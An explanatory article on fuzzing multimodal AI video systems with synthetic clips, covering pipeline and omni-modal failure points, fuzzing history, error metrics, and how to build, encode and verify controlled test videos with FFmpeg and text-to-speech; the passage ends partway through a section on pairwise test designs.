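# Fuzzing multimodal AI systems with synthetic video, speech and text

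## What is synthetic fuzzing, and which parts of a video system does it test?

Synthetic fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program generates many artificial or altered inputs, feeds them to the software and looks for the ones that make it fail. For systems that analyse video, the inputs are short clips. The tester decides what text appears on screen, what a computer-generated voice says, how loud the background noise is and when each of these happens, so the correct transcript of a clip is known before the test begins. The system under test is the product or component that receives the clips, such as a single speech recogniser or a whole service that summarises uploaded videos.

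Most video systems follow one of two designs. A pipeline uses separate components to extract speech, on-screen text and objects, and a language model combines their outputs. An omni-modal model takes video, audio and text directly as input. Both can return a fluent but wrong account of a video, with no hint of which step failed.

### One clip through a pipeline

A test clip might last 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, or 900 frames, with a plain grey background. Near the start, the text "GATE 14" appears in white letters for two seconds. A little later, a synthetic voice says "the north gate closes at nine fifteen tonight", and a subtitle track contains the same words. The tester then asks the system for the number shown on screen and the closing time.

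A decoder first unpacks the video file, which is a container that holds compressed pictures, compressed sound and sometimes subtitles as separate streams, each with its own timestamps. Mistakes here are easy to overlook because every later component can work correctly on the wrong input. For example, if a file has two audio tracks and the software always takes the first, it will process the wrong sound whenever the second is the one it needs.

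The next step is frame sampling, which picks a few frames and ignores the rest. NVIDIA's *VSS Blueprint Architecture*, which documents a video search and summarisation pipeline, gives the example of sampling 8 of the 900 frames in a 30-second chunk. If evenly spaced, those frames are almost four seconds apart, so a sign visible for two seconds can fall between them and no later component will receive it.

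Many pipelines also cut the video into scenes, partly because a language model can take only a limited amount of text at once. Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer with LLM prompts* describes a service that splits a video into sections based on its scenes and on how much fits in a prompt, the text sent to the language model. A cut between the sign and the spoken sentence would put the gate number in one section and the closing time in another, so a summary built section by section might never connect them.

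Optical character recognition (OCR) then turns the lettering in the sampled frames into characters. Pipelines tend to filter this text. *EC-RAG* (2026), a pipeline for long videos, keeps a piece of text only if the OCR software's confidence in it exceeds a set threshold, and Microsoft removes small on-screen text before building the prompt. Filtering makes sense when space is limited, but a video whose sign fell below the threshold can produce exactly the same prompt as a video with no sign. *EC-RAG* also converts the object detector's boxes into sentences such as "person A is to the left of person B", so a doubtful detection that is kept appears in the prompt as a fact.

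Meanwhile, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the sound into text. Suppose it returns "fifty" where the voice said "fifteen", while the subtitle extractor, which only copies existing text, returns the sentence correctly. The language model receives both versions. If it uses the subtitle, the answer is right, and a tester who checks only the answer will miss the ASR error. On the next video, which has no subtitles, the same fault produces a wrong closing time.

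The last step assembles everything into the prompt. Microsoft's service tags each kind of evidence, such as OCR, transcript or detected objects. A sample in the Chinese edition of Microsoft's documentation, *具有 LLM 提示的 Azure AI 影片索引器*, covers the first 41 seconds of a clip about outfits at the 2018 Grammy awards. It lists one detected object (a necktie), some on-screen text including "TROPHy" with a lower-case y, and the start of the transcript. The tags have no place for a confidence score, so the language model has little information about which lines are less reliable.

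This final stage can go wrong even with good evidence. *SleuthVLM* (Wu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had to say what the host of an 83-minute stream was talking about when a viewer first commented. The model worked with frames, a timed transcript and a tool for listening to the audio. Neither the OCR nor the ASR was at fault. The model located the comment at 5:19 and the word "business" at 5:18.8, but failed to connect them and answered "Money".

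In the same paper, Wu and colleagues removed the transcript from their system, which normally searches a muted video alongside the text of its speech. Accuracy fell by 17.4 percentage points on a benchmark of clips up to a minute long and by 16.6 points on one with videos of 10 to 90 minutes. Despite these large losses, the system still answered 62.9% of the multiple-choice questions about short clips correctly, so a service's speech recogniser could stop working altogether without the failure being obvious.

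Some information never enters a transcript. In the long-video benchmark, about a quarter of the questions depend on music or other non-speech sound. The transcripts in *SleuthVLM* mark any stretch of three seconds or more without words as a gap, which indicates to the language model that something other than speech may be happening, but not what it is.

### The same clip in an omni-modal model

An omni-modal model has fewer separate parts. *OmniDrop* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an audio encoder and a video encoder convert the signals into tokens, the small numerical units that a language model processes. The language model receives the audio and video tokens interleaved by time.

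*Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how a current model processes video and audio. The model samples frames from the video and passes them to a vision encoder. It resamples the audio to 16 kHz and computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, using 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder shrinks this by a factor of 16, to one token per 160 milliseconds. The model then puts the audio and video tokens in time order, with timestamps written as text. Our 30-second clip would become about 188 audio tokens, and the word "fifteen" would take up about three of them if it lasts half a second.

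The gate sign can still fall between sampled frames, and "fifteen" can still be mistaken for "fifty", but these errors are harder to trace. In a pipeline, the tester can compare the transcript and the OCR output with the script. Here the intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Asking the model for a transcript helps a bit, but the transcript comes from a separate prompt and may not match what the model relied on for its original answer. So the tester mostly has to vary one stream at a time and check whether the answer changes.

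Pipelines are still competitive with models that process video and sound directly. *SleuthVLM* averaged 75.0% over four benchmarks using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text), with a transcript in place of the sound. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took in picture and sound directly, averaged 72.4%. Part of the reason is that the *SleuthVLM* system works as an agent that searches the transcript, picks a moment and then looks at frames from that moment. This complicates testing because the frames such a system examines depend on the question, so it may miss a sign when asked one question but notice it when asked another.

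### From random characters to wrong answers

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace fuzzing to a stormy night when one of them had logged in from home over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters on the line, which kept crashing ordinary programs. A project in a graduate operating systems course at the University of Wisconsin followed in the autumn of 1988. The group wrote a program called fuzz, which produced streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard UNIX programs. On six UNIX systems, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs they tried crashed or hung.

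Miller and colleagues used a deliberately crude test for failure. A program failed if it crashed or looped forever and succeeded if it ended normally. They stated that success did not show that the output was correct. Their fuzz program also let the user set the seed of its random number generator, so that anyone could repeat a test exactly. Making tests repeatable in this way is still good practice when fuzzing with video clips.

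*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) reduces three decades of fuzzers to one loop. The fuzzer picks a configuration, such as a starting file and how heavily to alter it, generates test cases from it, and runs the program on them. A rule called the bug oracle decides whether each run was a failure. The fuzzer then uses the results to update its configurations and repeats the loop. The survey sorts fuzzers by how much they can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, and a grey-box fuzzer collects some partial information that takes little computation to gather. Anyone testing a commercial video service from outside is doing black-box fuzzing.

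Manès and colleagues define fuzzing more narrowly than people in machine learning now do. In their definition, some of the inputs must lie outside what the program expects, and fuzz testing looks for violations of a security policy. "Synthetic fuzzing" uses the same loop without requiring either condition. The gate clip, for example, is an ordinary video, and a wrong closing time is not a security flaw.

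The most successful grey-box tools, such as AFL and libFuzzer, use coverage guidance. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, makes random changes to them, and adds a changed input to the collection if it makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached. Over many rounds, the fuzzer reaches parts of the program that purely random input would almost never reach.

Code coverage doesn't work as a guide for fuzzing neural networks, because a network is mostly a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, so very different inputs run the same lines of code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, instead tracked the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An input counts as new if its activations are further than a set distance from all those seen before. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 98% validation accuracy, to which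 they had deliberately added a badly written calculation. No image in the standard digit dataset triggered the fault, but the fuzzer quickly found inputs that did.

That fault produced an invalid number, which a program can detect as easily as a crash. The failures that matter most in current systems are harder to detect. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that report things that are false or absent from the input. Its fuzzer starts from 2,170 pairs of an image and a question and adds distracting backgrounds, extra copies of images, irrelevant context and misleading claims of authority. Error rates rose, but the average prompt also grew to nearly seventeen times its original length, so some of the increase may reflect general trouble with long inputs.

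*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the fuzzer. One vision-language model writes questions about images, a second answers them, and the training favours questions that the second gets wrong. After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions had dropped from 86.58% to 65.53%. This drop is evidence that the search works, but the lower figure doesn't estimate the target's accuracy on ordinary questions, because the generator had learned to avoid those. Both of these projects alter only images and text, not sound or video.

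The oracle becomes the hard part of fuzzing when the typical failure is a plausible wrong answer. Miller's group could check for a crash file, but someone testing a video summariser has to know what the summary should have contained. Testers can know this most easily if they made the video themselves.

### Generating, mutating and editing

There are three ways to get a test clip, and they differ in how much of the clip the tester knows.

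Generating an input means building it from scratch. Lau, Tan and colleagues studied this approach for speech in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech* (2023), using a tool called CrossASR. It converts written sentences to audio with text-to-speech (TTS) software and gives the audio to speech recognisers. The written sentence is the correct transcript, so nobody has to listen to the audio and transcribe it. A short script can generate a whole video in the same way by adding rendered text and a subtitle track.

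Mutating means altering an existing input with a known answer. This is quick to set up, but a mutation can unintentionally change the right answer. Xu and colleagues flip images horizontally and treat a changed count of objects as a failure, which is fair because flipping does not add or remove objects. But flipping a picture that contains the text GATE 14 makes the text run backwards, and it changes the answer to a question about what stands to the left of the gate.

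In traditional software, generation tends to cover more code than mutation. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study of the PNG image format in which mutation achieved on average 24% of the code coverage that generation did. I don't expect the figure itself to carry over to neural networks, where code coverage means little.

Editing means deliberately changing part of a real recording, for instance by laying a generated caption over street footage or replacing two seconds of its soundtrack. It is a kind of mutation, but it deserves its own name because the rest of the clip keeps the lighting, camera shake and background sound of a real place, and the tester knows for certain only what the changed part contains. If the footage already contained a shop sign that nobody had labeled, an OCR result that correctly includes the sign will look like an error.

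### Benchmarks, adversarial examples and load tests

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same questions, so their scores are directly comparable. On Video-MME-v2, which has 3,200 questions about 800 videos, *SleuthVLM* scores 77.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 71.0%. A fuzzer keeps making new inputs and may favour the kinds that the system being tested gets wrong, so the failure rates it reports for two systems usually are not comparable. Zhou and colleagues argue that models quickly score so well on fixed tests that the tests stop revealing weaknesses. A tester can also turn a fuzzer's output into a benchmark by saving a batch of generated clips and running every system on it. Much of the published evidence about generated media comes from fixed sets of this kind.

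Adversarial examples are inputs optimised to fool a particular model. Noise illustrates how they differ from fuzzing. *TensorFuzz* can add random noise to an image while capping the change to any one pixel. An attacker with access to the model's internals could keep to the same cap but calculate which change to each pixel would most increase the chance of a wrong answer. The two altered images might look identical to a person, but the attacker's would almost never arise by chance. *FuzzingRL* falls between fuzzing and adversarial attack because it trains against one model, although its questions also lowered the accuracy of others.

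Load testing checks whether a service stays up. A tester might upload a slide show with tens of thousands of scene changes, which compresses to a fairly small file but can exhaust a scene detector's memory. The accuracy of the summary does not matter in a load test, but the same clip could be used for fuzzing if the tester also checked the output.

### Counting errors in text

For speech recognition the standard measure is word error rate (WER). Line up the output with the correct text, count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number of words N in the correct text:

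WER = (S + D + I) / N

The sentence in the gate clip, "the north gate closes at nine fifteen tonight", has eight words. If the recogniser returns "north gate closes at nine fifty tonight", it has deleted "the" and substituted "fifty" for "fifteen", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 25%. The two errors count equally, although the first is harmless and the second could make someone arrive after the gate closes. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit.

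Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, and suits OCR better. GATE 14 has seven characters, counting the space. If the software returns GATE I4, with a capital I for the digit 1, it has made one substitution, and the CER is 1/7, about 14%. One of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%. The two numbers are equally correct, but a report that gives only one can make the same mistake look trivial or severe.

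Both rates also depend on how the tester cleans up the text before scoring. Lau and colleagues convert everything to lower case, strip punctuation except apostrophes, expand abbreviations and turn numerals into words, so that "1" and "one" count as the same. After lower-casing, the stray y in "TROPHy" would not count as an error. In clips full of times and prices, however, a correct transcript can register as an error, because stripping punctuation from "9:15" before converting numerals leaves "915".

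### Why generate the media at all

Although these systems will face real recordings in use, synthetic clips are useful for testing mainly because the correct answers are already known. Lau and colleagues describe recording and transcribing speech by hand as laborious and costly, and a full video test needs more than a transcript. Someone would have to note every sign and sound in a real recording, and when each one occurs. For a generated clip, the script that produced it already lists them.

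Control over the conditions matters nearly as much. In real footage, a dim station is often also noisy and has small signs, so a failure there could have several causes. With synthetic video, a tester can make twenty versions of the gate clip that differ only in letter height and find the size at which the number disappears from the output. The tester can just as easily request a combination that might take months to film, such as a sign in a rarely used script that appears for two seconds while a siren drowns out the announcement.

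Generated clips are cheap enough to make by the thousand, and they need not show or record real people. A hospital testing a system that summarises patient interviews can therefore do much of the work before using any patient's face or voice.

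## How is a controlled test video built?

The tester first writes down the correct answer, then makes a video to match it. Ordinary tools are enough. One program draws text on blank frames, another converts a sentence to speech, and a third combines the frames and audio into a video file. The tester must also check that the finished file contains the planned content, because otherwise the system under test could describe the clip correctly and still be marked wrong.

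Bureau Veritas' *Attacking AI Video Processing Tools* describes a set of open-source Python scripts by Patrick Double, a security engineer at the testing company. They rely on FFmpeg, a free program for processing video and audio, and on a text-to-speech program, either espeak-ng or the `say` command built into Macs. The general-purpose script, `text-to-video.py`, takes a sentence and produces a video with visible text, an audio track and embedded subtitles. Its main controls are:

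- font size (32 pixels by default), font colour (white), background colour (black) and the margin around the text (10 pixels)
- duration (10 seconds) and maximum width (1280 pixels)
- generated speech, on or off, with a separate text for the voice if it should differ from the text on screen
- the volume of the white noise that fills the audio track when speech is off (−30 decibels)
- the subtitle language, as a three-letter code (`eng`)

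Double wrote the scripts for security testing, so the spoken words can differ from the words on the sign. Some of the other choices account for how real services behave. The audio track defaults to quiet noise because some video processors reject files with no sound, and Bureau Veritas notes that some speech recognisers work better if the speech stops before the video ends.

The script has no options for setting the font, when the text appears or when the voice begins, and speech replaces the noise instead of mixing with it. To make a clip with a brief sign followed by an announcement over noise, a builder has to extend the script or call FFmpeg directly. This section's example is a 12-second clip of that kind, in which the text "GATE 14" appears for two seconds and a synthetic voice later says "gate fourteen closes at nine fifteen tonight".

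NVIDIA's *Synthetic Video Generation* documents the video generator in AIPerf, a benchmarking tool that measures how fast a model responds. The generator draws moving shapes, a clock on a grid or random pixels, at whatever size, frame rate and duration the user requests, and it can add a soundtrack of random noise. A seed makes the output repeatable. Because it was built for speed tests, the generator has no option for speech or chosen text. But its clock pattern prints the frame number on each frame, and a tester could use those numbers to find out which frames a system processed.

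### Drawing the text

It helps to choose text that a language model can't guess. A model may output the word STOP for a red octagon without using OCR, but nothing in a plain grey video suggests 14 rather than 37. The gate number in our clip is both shown on screen and spoken, so the builder also makes one copy without the sign and one without the voice to find out which the system used.

FFmpeg's `drawtext` filter draws characters from a font onto each frame. If the builder doesn't name a font file, the filter can fall back on the family "Sans", which may be a different typeface on another computer. Clips built on the two computers with the same settings would then have different letter shapes. A character missing from the font is a worse problem, because the frame may show an empty box where the saved answer has a letter.

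Outside the most common alphabets, a font may well lack the letters that the test text needs. For *KazakhOCR*, Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) generated test images of Kazakh, which is written in Arabic, Cyrillic and Latin scripts. They checked 2,491 downloaded fonts for the necessary letters and found 1,376 that worked for Latin, 431 for Cyrillic and only 135 for Arabic. Without that check, a font chosen at random for the Arabic text would have been unsuitable about 95% of the time.

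`drawtext` can also change the text it draws. By default, it treats a backslash as an instruction to print the next character, so the path `C:\temp` appears on screen as `C:temp`. It also replaces anything of the form `%{...}` with a computed value, such as the time or the frame number. Fuzzers often use test strings full of odd punctuation, which are especially likely to trigger these changes. To print the text exactly as written, the builder can put it in a separate file and set the filter's `expansion` option to `none`.

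Whether anyone can read the text depends partly on its contrast with the background. W3C's *Technique G18*, a guideline from the organisation that sets web standards, gives the usual formula. It first divides each colour channel's 8-bit value by 255 to get a number c between 0 and 1, and then converts c to a linear scale:

c / 12.92 if c ≤ 0.04045, otherwise ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The relative luminance L, or brightness as the eye weighs it, combines the converted red, green and blue values:

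L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

If L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, then

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

White on black has a contrast ratio of 21:1, the maximum. White on a medium grey with all three channels at 128 has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.266, or 3.9:1. This is below the 4.5:1 that W3C requires for ordinary text, although most people would have no trouble reading the text. The gate clip uses a darker grey, with channels at 64, which raises the ratio to 10.4:1.

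Gagnier and colleagues used a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 for their images. They chose the other settings at random within fixed ranges: font size from 24 to 56, noise level from 4 to 18, blur from 0 to 0.8 and rotation of up to 3 degrees in either direction. These ranges imitate scanned documents fairly well, but a tester who wants to find out how faint text must be before OCR fails has to include text below the minimum contrast.

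W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.6* derives the 4.5:1 contrast ratio from human eyesight. It starts from a 3:1 minimum for people with normal sight and multiplies it by 1.5 to allow for the weaker contrast sensitivity that goes with 20/40 vision. The ratio is a convenient common reference point, but it doesn't directly show whether OCR can read the text.

The formula also ignores hue. Pure red text on the medium grey has a ratio of 1.01:1, though many people would see the letters clearly. Software that converts frames to greyscale might detect almost none of the text.

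### Generating the speech

A TTS program has to turn written forms such as "14" or "9:15" into words before it can pronounce them, and often several readings are possible. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026), a pronunciation test for Chinese news, notes that a program may read a sports score such as 96-91 as a range. A program can also mistake the hyphen in an aircraft's model number for a minus sign. With programming terms, a voice may pronounce "API" as a single word or run the parts of a variable name together, as *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes.

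These mistakes are common even in good systems. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test on dates, prices, abbreviations, serial numbers and formulas. The best system overall read 68.7% of the Chinese items and 65.7% of the English ones correctly. A language model judged the readings from an automatic transcript, so some of its verdicts may be wrong. The items were difficult by design, so the failure rate on ordinary sentences should be much lower. But test clips tend to be full of numbers and codes, because those have a single right answer.

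The simplest precaution is to write numbers out as words before synthesis. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of business speech that mixes languages, used fixed rules to spell out phone numbers and any run of four or more digits one digit at a time, so "ID7824956" became "ID seven eight two four nine five six". It left shorter numbers unchanged, so the TTS program would still receive "gate 14" and could say "gate one four". Our builder types "fourteen" instead. *CoSE-E* then used a language model to expand abbreviations and symbols. A model can change more than it was asked to, so the builder should save the text that comes out of such a step.

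The saved record also has to allow for different ways of writing the same words. Suppose a recogniser transcribes our seven-word sentence, "gate fourteen closes at nine fifteen tonight", as "gate 14 closes at 9:15 tonight". Unless the scoring program converts between digits and words, it counts two substitutions and a deletion, for a WER of 3/7, or 43%, although the recogniser got every word right. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) shows how much number formats can affect WER on a common benchmark. It also reports that many researchers clean up transcripts with the code published alongside the speech recogniser Whisper, and that this code does only basic clean-up for languages other than English. A builder can avoid most of this trouble by listing the acceptable written forms when making the clip.

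Even when numbers are spelled out, a low-quality synthetic voice may drop the end of "fifteen" so that it sounds like "fifty", which makes the answer key wrong for any listener. Someone should listen to each new voice say the words that matter before noise is added, because noise makes the speech harder to judge.

### Adding noise at a known level

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise. In decibels,

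SNR = 10 log₁₀ (P_speech / P_noise)

At 0 dB the two are equally powerful, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise. To reach a chosen SNR, the builder multiplies the noise by a gain a and adds it to the speech. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, the documentation of a function in a widely used machine-learning library, gives the formula:

y = x + a n, where a = √( (‖x‖² / ‖n‖²) × 10^(−SNR/10) )

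Here x is the speech, n is the noise, y is the mixture, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the samples in x. x and n must have the same number of samples.

Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.1 and the noise 0.2, so their powers are 0.01 and 0.04. For an SNR of 10 dB, the gain applied to the noise is √(0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.158. The scaled noise then has a level of about 0.032 and a power of 0.001, one-tenth of the power of the speech.

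The builder should calculate the gain from the speech alone and then use it for the noise throughout the clip. In our clip the voice speaks for three seconds out of twelve. If the builder applies the formula to the whole soundtrack, the nine seconds of silence reduce the average speech power to a quarter of its true value. The function then makes the noise 6 dB too quiet, and a clip labelled 10 dB has an SNR of about 16 dB while the voice is speaking.

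A volume setting such as the −30 dB in Bureau Veritas' script fixes the level of the noise regardless of the level of the speech, so it is not an SNR. At the same noise volume, a softer voice has a lower SNR, so a difference in results between two voices could be due to the difference in SNR.

The type of noise also matters, because different types mask different parts of speech at the same SNR. FFmpeg can generate white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, and pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies, among other kinds. Its generator also accepts a seed, so the same noise can be reproduced. If the mixture is too loud for the file format, its peaks flatten and the sound distorts. Lowering the volume of the whole mixture prevents this without changing the SNR.

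### Placing events on the timeline

A video at f frames per second shows frame n at n / f seconds, counting from frame 0. An event that lasts from time t₁ until just before time t₂ therefore occupies these frames:

first frame = ⌈t₁ × f⌉, last frame = ⌈t₂ × f⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At 30 frames per second, a sign visible from second 3 to second 5 appears in 60 frames, numbered 90 to 149.

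In FFmpeg, the condition `gte(t,3)*lt(t,5)` shows the text for the intended 60 frames. The more obvious condition, `between(t,3,5)`, includes both end points, so the text also appears on frame 150 and lasts for 61 frames. The extra frame rarely matters for a two-second sign, but it matters a lot in a test of very brief text, where text meant to last one frame might last two.

Much American video described as "30 frames per second" actually runs at 30000/1001, or about 29.97. The difference is negligible in a 12-second clip, but after an hour a builder who assumed 30 would be off by about 108 frames. If a later step converts the video to another rate, FFmpeg drops or duplicates frames. Converting from 30 to 25 drops one frame in six, so a word visible for only one frame may disappear.

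Speech needs its own offset, which the `adelay` filter creates by putting silence in front of the recording. The filter takes a separate delay for each audio channel and doesn't delay any channel without one. For a stereo file, `adelay=6000` delays only the left channel by six seconds, so a system that merges the channels will receive the announcement twice. The option `all=1` applies the delay to every channel.

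Subtitles come last because they have to match the speech, and its length is unknown until the TTS program has produced it. Many voices also add a little silence at the beginning, so it is better to measure when the first word starts than to assume it. Each subtitle has text, a start time and an end time. The language code is only a label, so a tester can give French subtitles the code for English to see how the mismatch affects the system. If the builder draws the subtitles onto the frames instead of embedding them, a pipeline has to use OCR to read them.

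### The finished clip and its record

The table lists the settings for the gate clip.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Picture | 1280 × 720 pixels, 30 frames per second, 12 seconds (360 frames) |
| Background | Plain grey, all channels at 64 |
| Text on screen | GATE 14, white, DejaVu Sans, font size 64, centred |
| Contrast ratio | 10.4:1 |
| Text visible | 3 to 5 seconds, frames 90 to 149 |
| Spoken text | "gate fourteen closes at nine fifteen tonight" |
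| Voice | espeak-ng, English, 6 to 9 seconds |
| Noise | Pink, throughout, 10 dB SNR during speech |
| Subtitles | Same words as the voice, 6 to 9 seconds, code `eng` |
| File | MP4 with H.264 video and AAC audio |

The last three seconds contain only noise, for the sake of recognisers that do badly when speech runs to the end of the file. Beside the video the builder saves the settings and a short record such as this one:

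```
file:            gate-0001.mp4
seed:            1401
software:        Python 3.12, FFmpeg 8.0, espeak-ng 1.52
font file:       DejaVuSans.ttf, version 2.37
on screen:       GATE 14
sent to voice:   gate fourteen closes at nine fifteen tonight
also accept:     gate 14; 9:15; 9.15
sign:            3.000 to 5.000 s, frames 90 to 149
speech:          6.000 to 9.000 s
subtitle:        6.000 to 9.000 s
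noise:           0.000 to 12.000 s
SHA-256:         64 hexadecimal digits, from the finished file
```

The seed reproduces the noise and any random choices, such as the gate number. A new version of the voice or the video encoder may still produce slightly different output from the same instructions, so the record includes software versions. The last line is a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so a tester can confirm months later that a clip is the same one that caused a failure. One of Double's other scripts, which alters the timestamps inside MP4 files, can also take a seed, log each change and add a hash.

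### Encoding, then checking what survived

Up to this point the builder has exact pixels and sound samples. Common video formats such as H.264 then discard some of that information to save space. They divide each frame into blocks and store fine detail approximately, which tends to blur thin strokes and create faint patterns around letters. At a low enough quality setting, a small 8 can look like a 3 or a 6. The saved answer is still 8, even though the digit is no longer legible in the video.

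Video compression degrades colour more than brightness. Most video stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so each block of four pixels shares one colour value. The red text on medium grey is affected most because only colour separates it from the background. White text on grey loses little, since it differs from its background only in brightness. Audio compression also changes the balance between speech and noise, especially at high frequencies.

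So the builder decodes the finished file and compares it with the plan. For the gate clip, sensible checks include the following:

- The file has one video, one audio and one subtitle stream, and 360 frames.
- Frames 89 and 150 show plain grey, while frames 90 and 149 show "GATE 14" in the right font.
- The contrast ratio, measured on the decoded pixels, is still close to 10.4:1.
- The speech starts at six seconds in every audio channel.
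- The subtitle text and times are the same as in the record.

Software can do most of this for thousands of clips. FFmpeg has a filter that runs Whisper on a soundtrack and saves the transcript. By default, the filter works on three seconds of sound at a time, which could split our announcement in two. According to its manual, stretches of 10 to 20 seconds give more accurate results.

However, it is risky to let an automatic transcript alone decide which clips to keep. If the builder discards every clip that Whisper transcribes wrongly, the remaining clips are the ones that are easy for speech recognisers, and the test will make other recognisers look better than they are. It is better to run Whisper on the clean voice before adding noise and to have a person listen whenever the transcript differs from the script. The same applies to checking small text with OCR.

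A lossless copy of the clip helps diagnose failures. If the system reads the gate number in the lossless version but not in the H.264 version, compression caused the failure. Many online services compress videos again after upload, and the tester usually can't see the result, so the tester's checks cover only the file as it was before upload.

### Natural-looking clips

White letters on a grey background and a robotic espeak voice don't resemble most real footage. To make the video more realistic, a builder can use voice cloning, which generates new speech in a recorded person's voice, or a model that generates video from a written description. However, the generated speech or video may not match the script, and results with a cloned voice may not predict results on real recordings.

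Video generators are particularly weak at rendering text. *VTR-Bench* (2026) tested 11 of them on prompts that specified the words to show. The best had an overall word error rate of 0.25, or roughly one error for every four words. Models that followed the requested scene and motion about equally well differed widely in how accurately they rendered the text. *TextVBench* (2026) describes misspelled brand names, a number on a phone screen that changes without warning, and a correct word that turns into a different one for a single frame. A builder who checked only one still image from such a clip could easily miss the bad frame, and would then blame the system under test for the generator's error if the system sampled that frame.

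Actions are unreliable too, as Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues found in *CounterVid* (2026) when they generated short clips that share a setting but differ in what happens. They used most of this material to train video models and set aside 2,910 samples to test them. The method starts with one frame from a real video. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model, suggests other actions that could follow, and an image editor draws the scene after each one. Claude compares the edited picture with the original and rewrites the instructions if the action is missing or the scene has changed, for up to five attempts. A video model then fills in the motion between the two pictures, producing 49 frames at 16 frames per second, or about three seconds.

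To measure quality, ten people reviewed each of 300 samples from the test set, some of which joined several clips together. They judged 87.8% of the answers correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. Poppi and colleagues then examined the 46 samples that the review had flagged for a doubtful answer, poor picture quality or both:

| Problem | Samples, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The requested action did not happen | 39 |
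| Visible generation errors | 18 |
| Ambiguous description of the action | 11 |
| The scene changed into a different one | 0 |
| Faults where clips were joined | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 46 because some samples had several problems. In one failure, the video was supposed to show someone sliding a sheet of graph paper, but the paper never moved. A tester who trusted the prompt would fail a model that correctly answered "nothing happens to the paper." The 39 samples are 13% of the 300, which is high for a test set because a good system's error rate might be lower.

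These failures passed the automatic check, probably in part because Claude examined only the edited picture and not the finished video. The check's results also depend on which model is used. When the team repeated Claude's accept-or-reject decisions with two open models on 5,000 samples, one agreed with Claude 93.6% of the time and the other 76.3%. The dataset of about 26,000 training pairs took around 3,000 hours of GPU time, whereas an ordinary laptop can draw the gate clip in seconds.

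None of the flagged samples involved a scene change, which suggests that generators are more reliable at producing the background than the event. A builder can therefore generate a station concourse with no lettering, check it for stray signs, and then draw "GATE 14" on top with FFmpeg. The sign may look pasted on, but its wording and timing are exact. When the event is generated, as in *CounterVid*, someone has to watch the finished clip and record what it actually shows.

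## Which settings should be tested next?

A script that can make one gate clip can make thousands, so the practical limit is how many clips the system under test can process. Suppose a tester wants to try five font sizes, four contrast ratios, three durations for the sign, five SNRs and three audio offsets, meaning starting times for the voice. Covering every combination takes

5 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 900 clips.

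At 12 seconds each, 900 clips make three hours of video, which is still manageable. But adding ten fonts and two voices would multiply the total by 20, to 18,000 clips and 60 hours. Many systems also answer the same clip differently from run to run, so each clip may need several runs.

### Sweeps, boundaries and random samples

The simplest way to save effort is a one-factor sweep, in which the tester starts from a clip that the system handles correctly and changes one setting at a time. With the values above, this takes 16 clips: the original plus 4 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 variations. The results are easy to interpret, because if the gate number disappears when only the font size changes, the font size is responsible. However, a sweep never combines two difficult settings. OCR software might read small letters at high contrast and large letters at low contrast, but fail on letters that are both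 small and faint.

Boundary values are settings close to the point where behaviour should change, which the documentation sometimes gives. If a system samples one frame per second, it can miss a sign visible for 0.9 seconds but not one visible for 1.1 seconds, so testing those two durations is more informative than testing two, four and six seconds. If a speech recogniser processes three seconds of sound at a time, a useful test places an important word across the three-second mark.

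If the boundary is unknown, the tester can find it by bisection. Suppose the system reads 64-pixel letters but not 8-pixel ones. The tester tries 36 pixels, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six clips are enough to locate the limit to within a pixel. Bisection assumes that larger letters are always easier to read. Compression and image resizing can make this false, so testing a few sizes on either side of the result is a useful check.

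Random sampling picks each setting by chance. If a fraction p of all combinations fail, the probability that n random clips include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the system fails only when the smallest letters have the faintest contrast, one combination in 20 fails. A random sample of 25 clips then has a 72% chance of including a failure, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Unlike sweeps and boundary tests, a random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate over the whole grid.

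### Pairwise designs

A pairwise design includes every pair of values at least once. Our example needs at least 25 clips, because five font sizes and five SNRs already make 25 pairs and each clip can contain only one of them. It turns out that 25 clips are enough for the other settings too. Number the values of each setting from 0, make one clip for each combination of font size f and SNR s, and choose the rest as follows:

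- contrast = (f + s) mod 5
- duration = (f + 2s) mod 5
- audio offset = (f + 3s) mod 5

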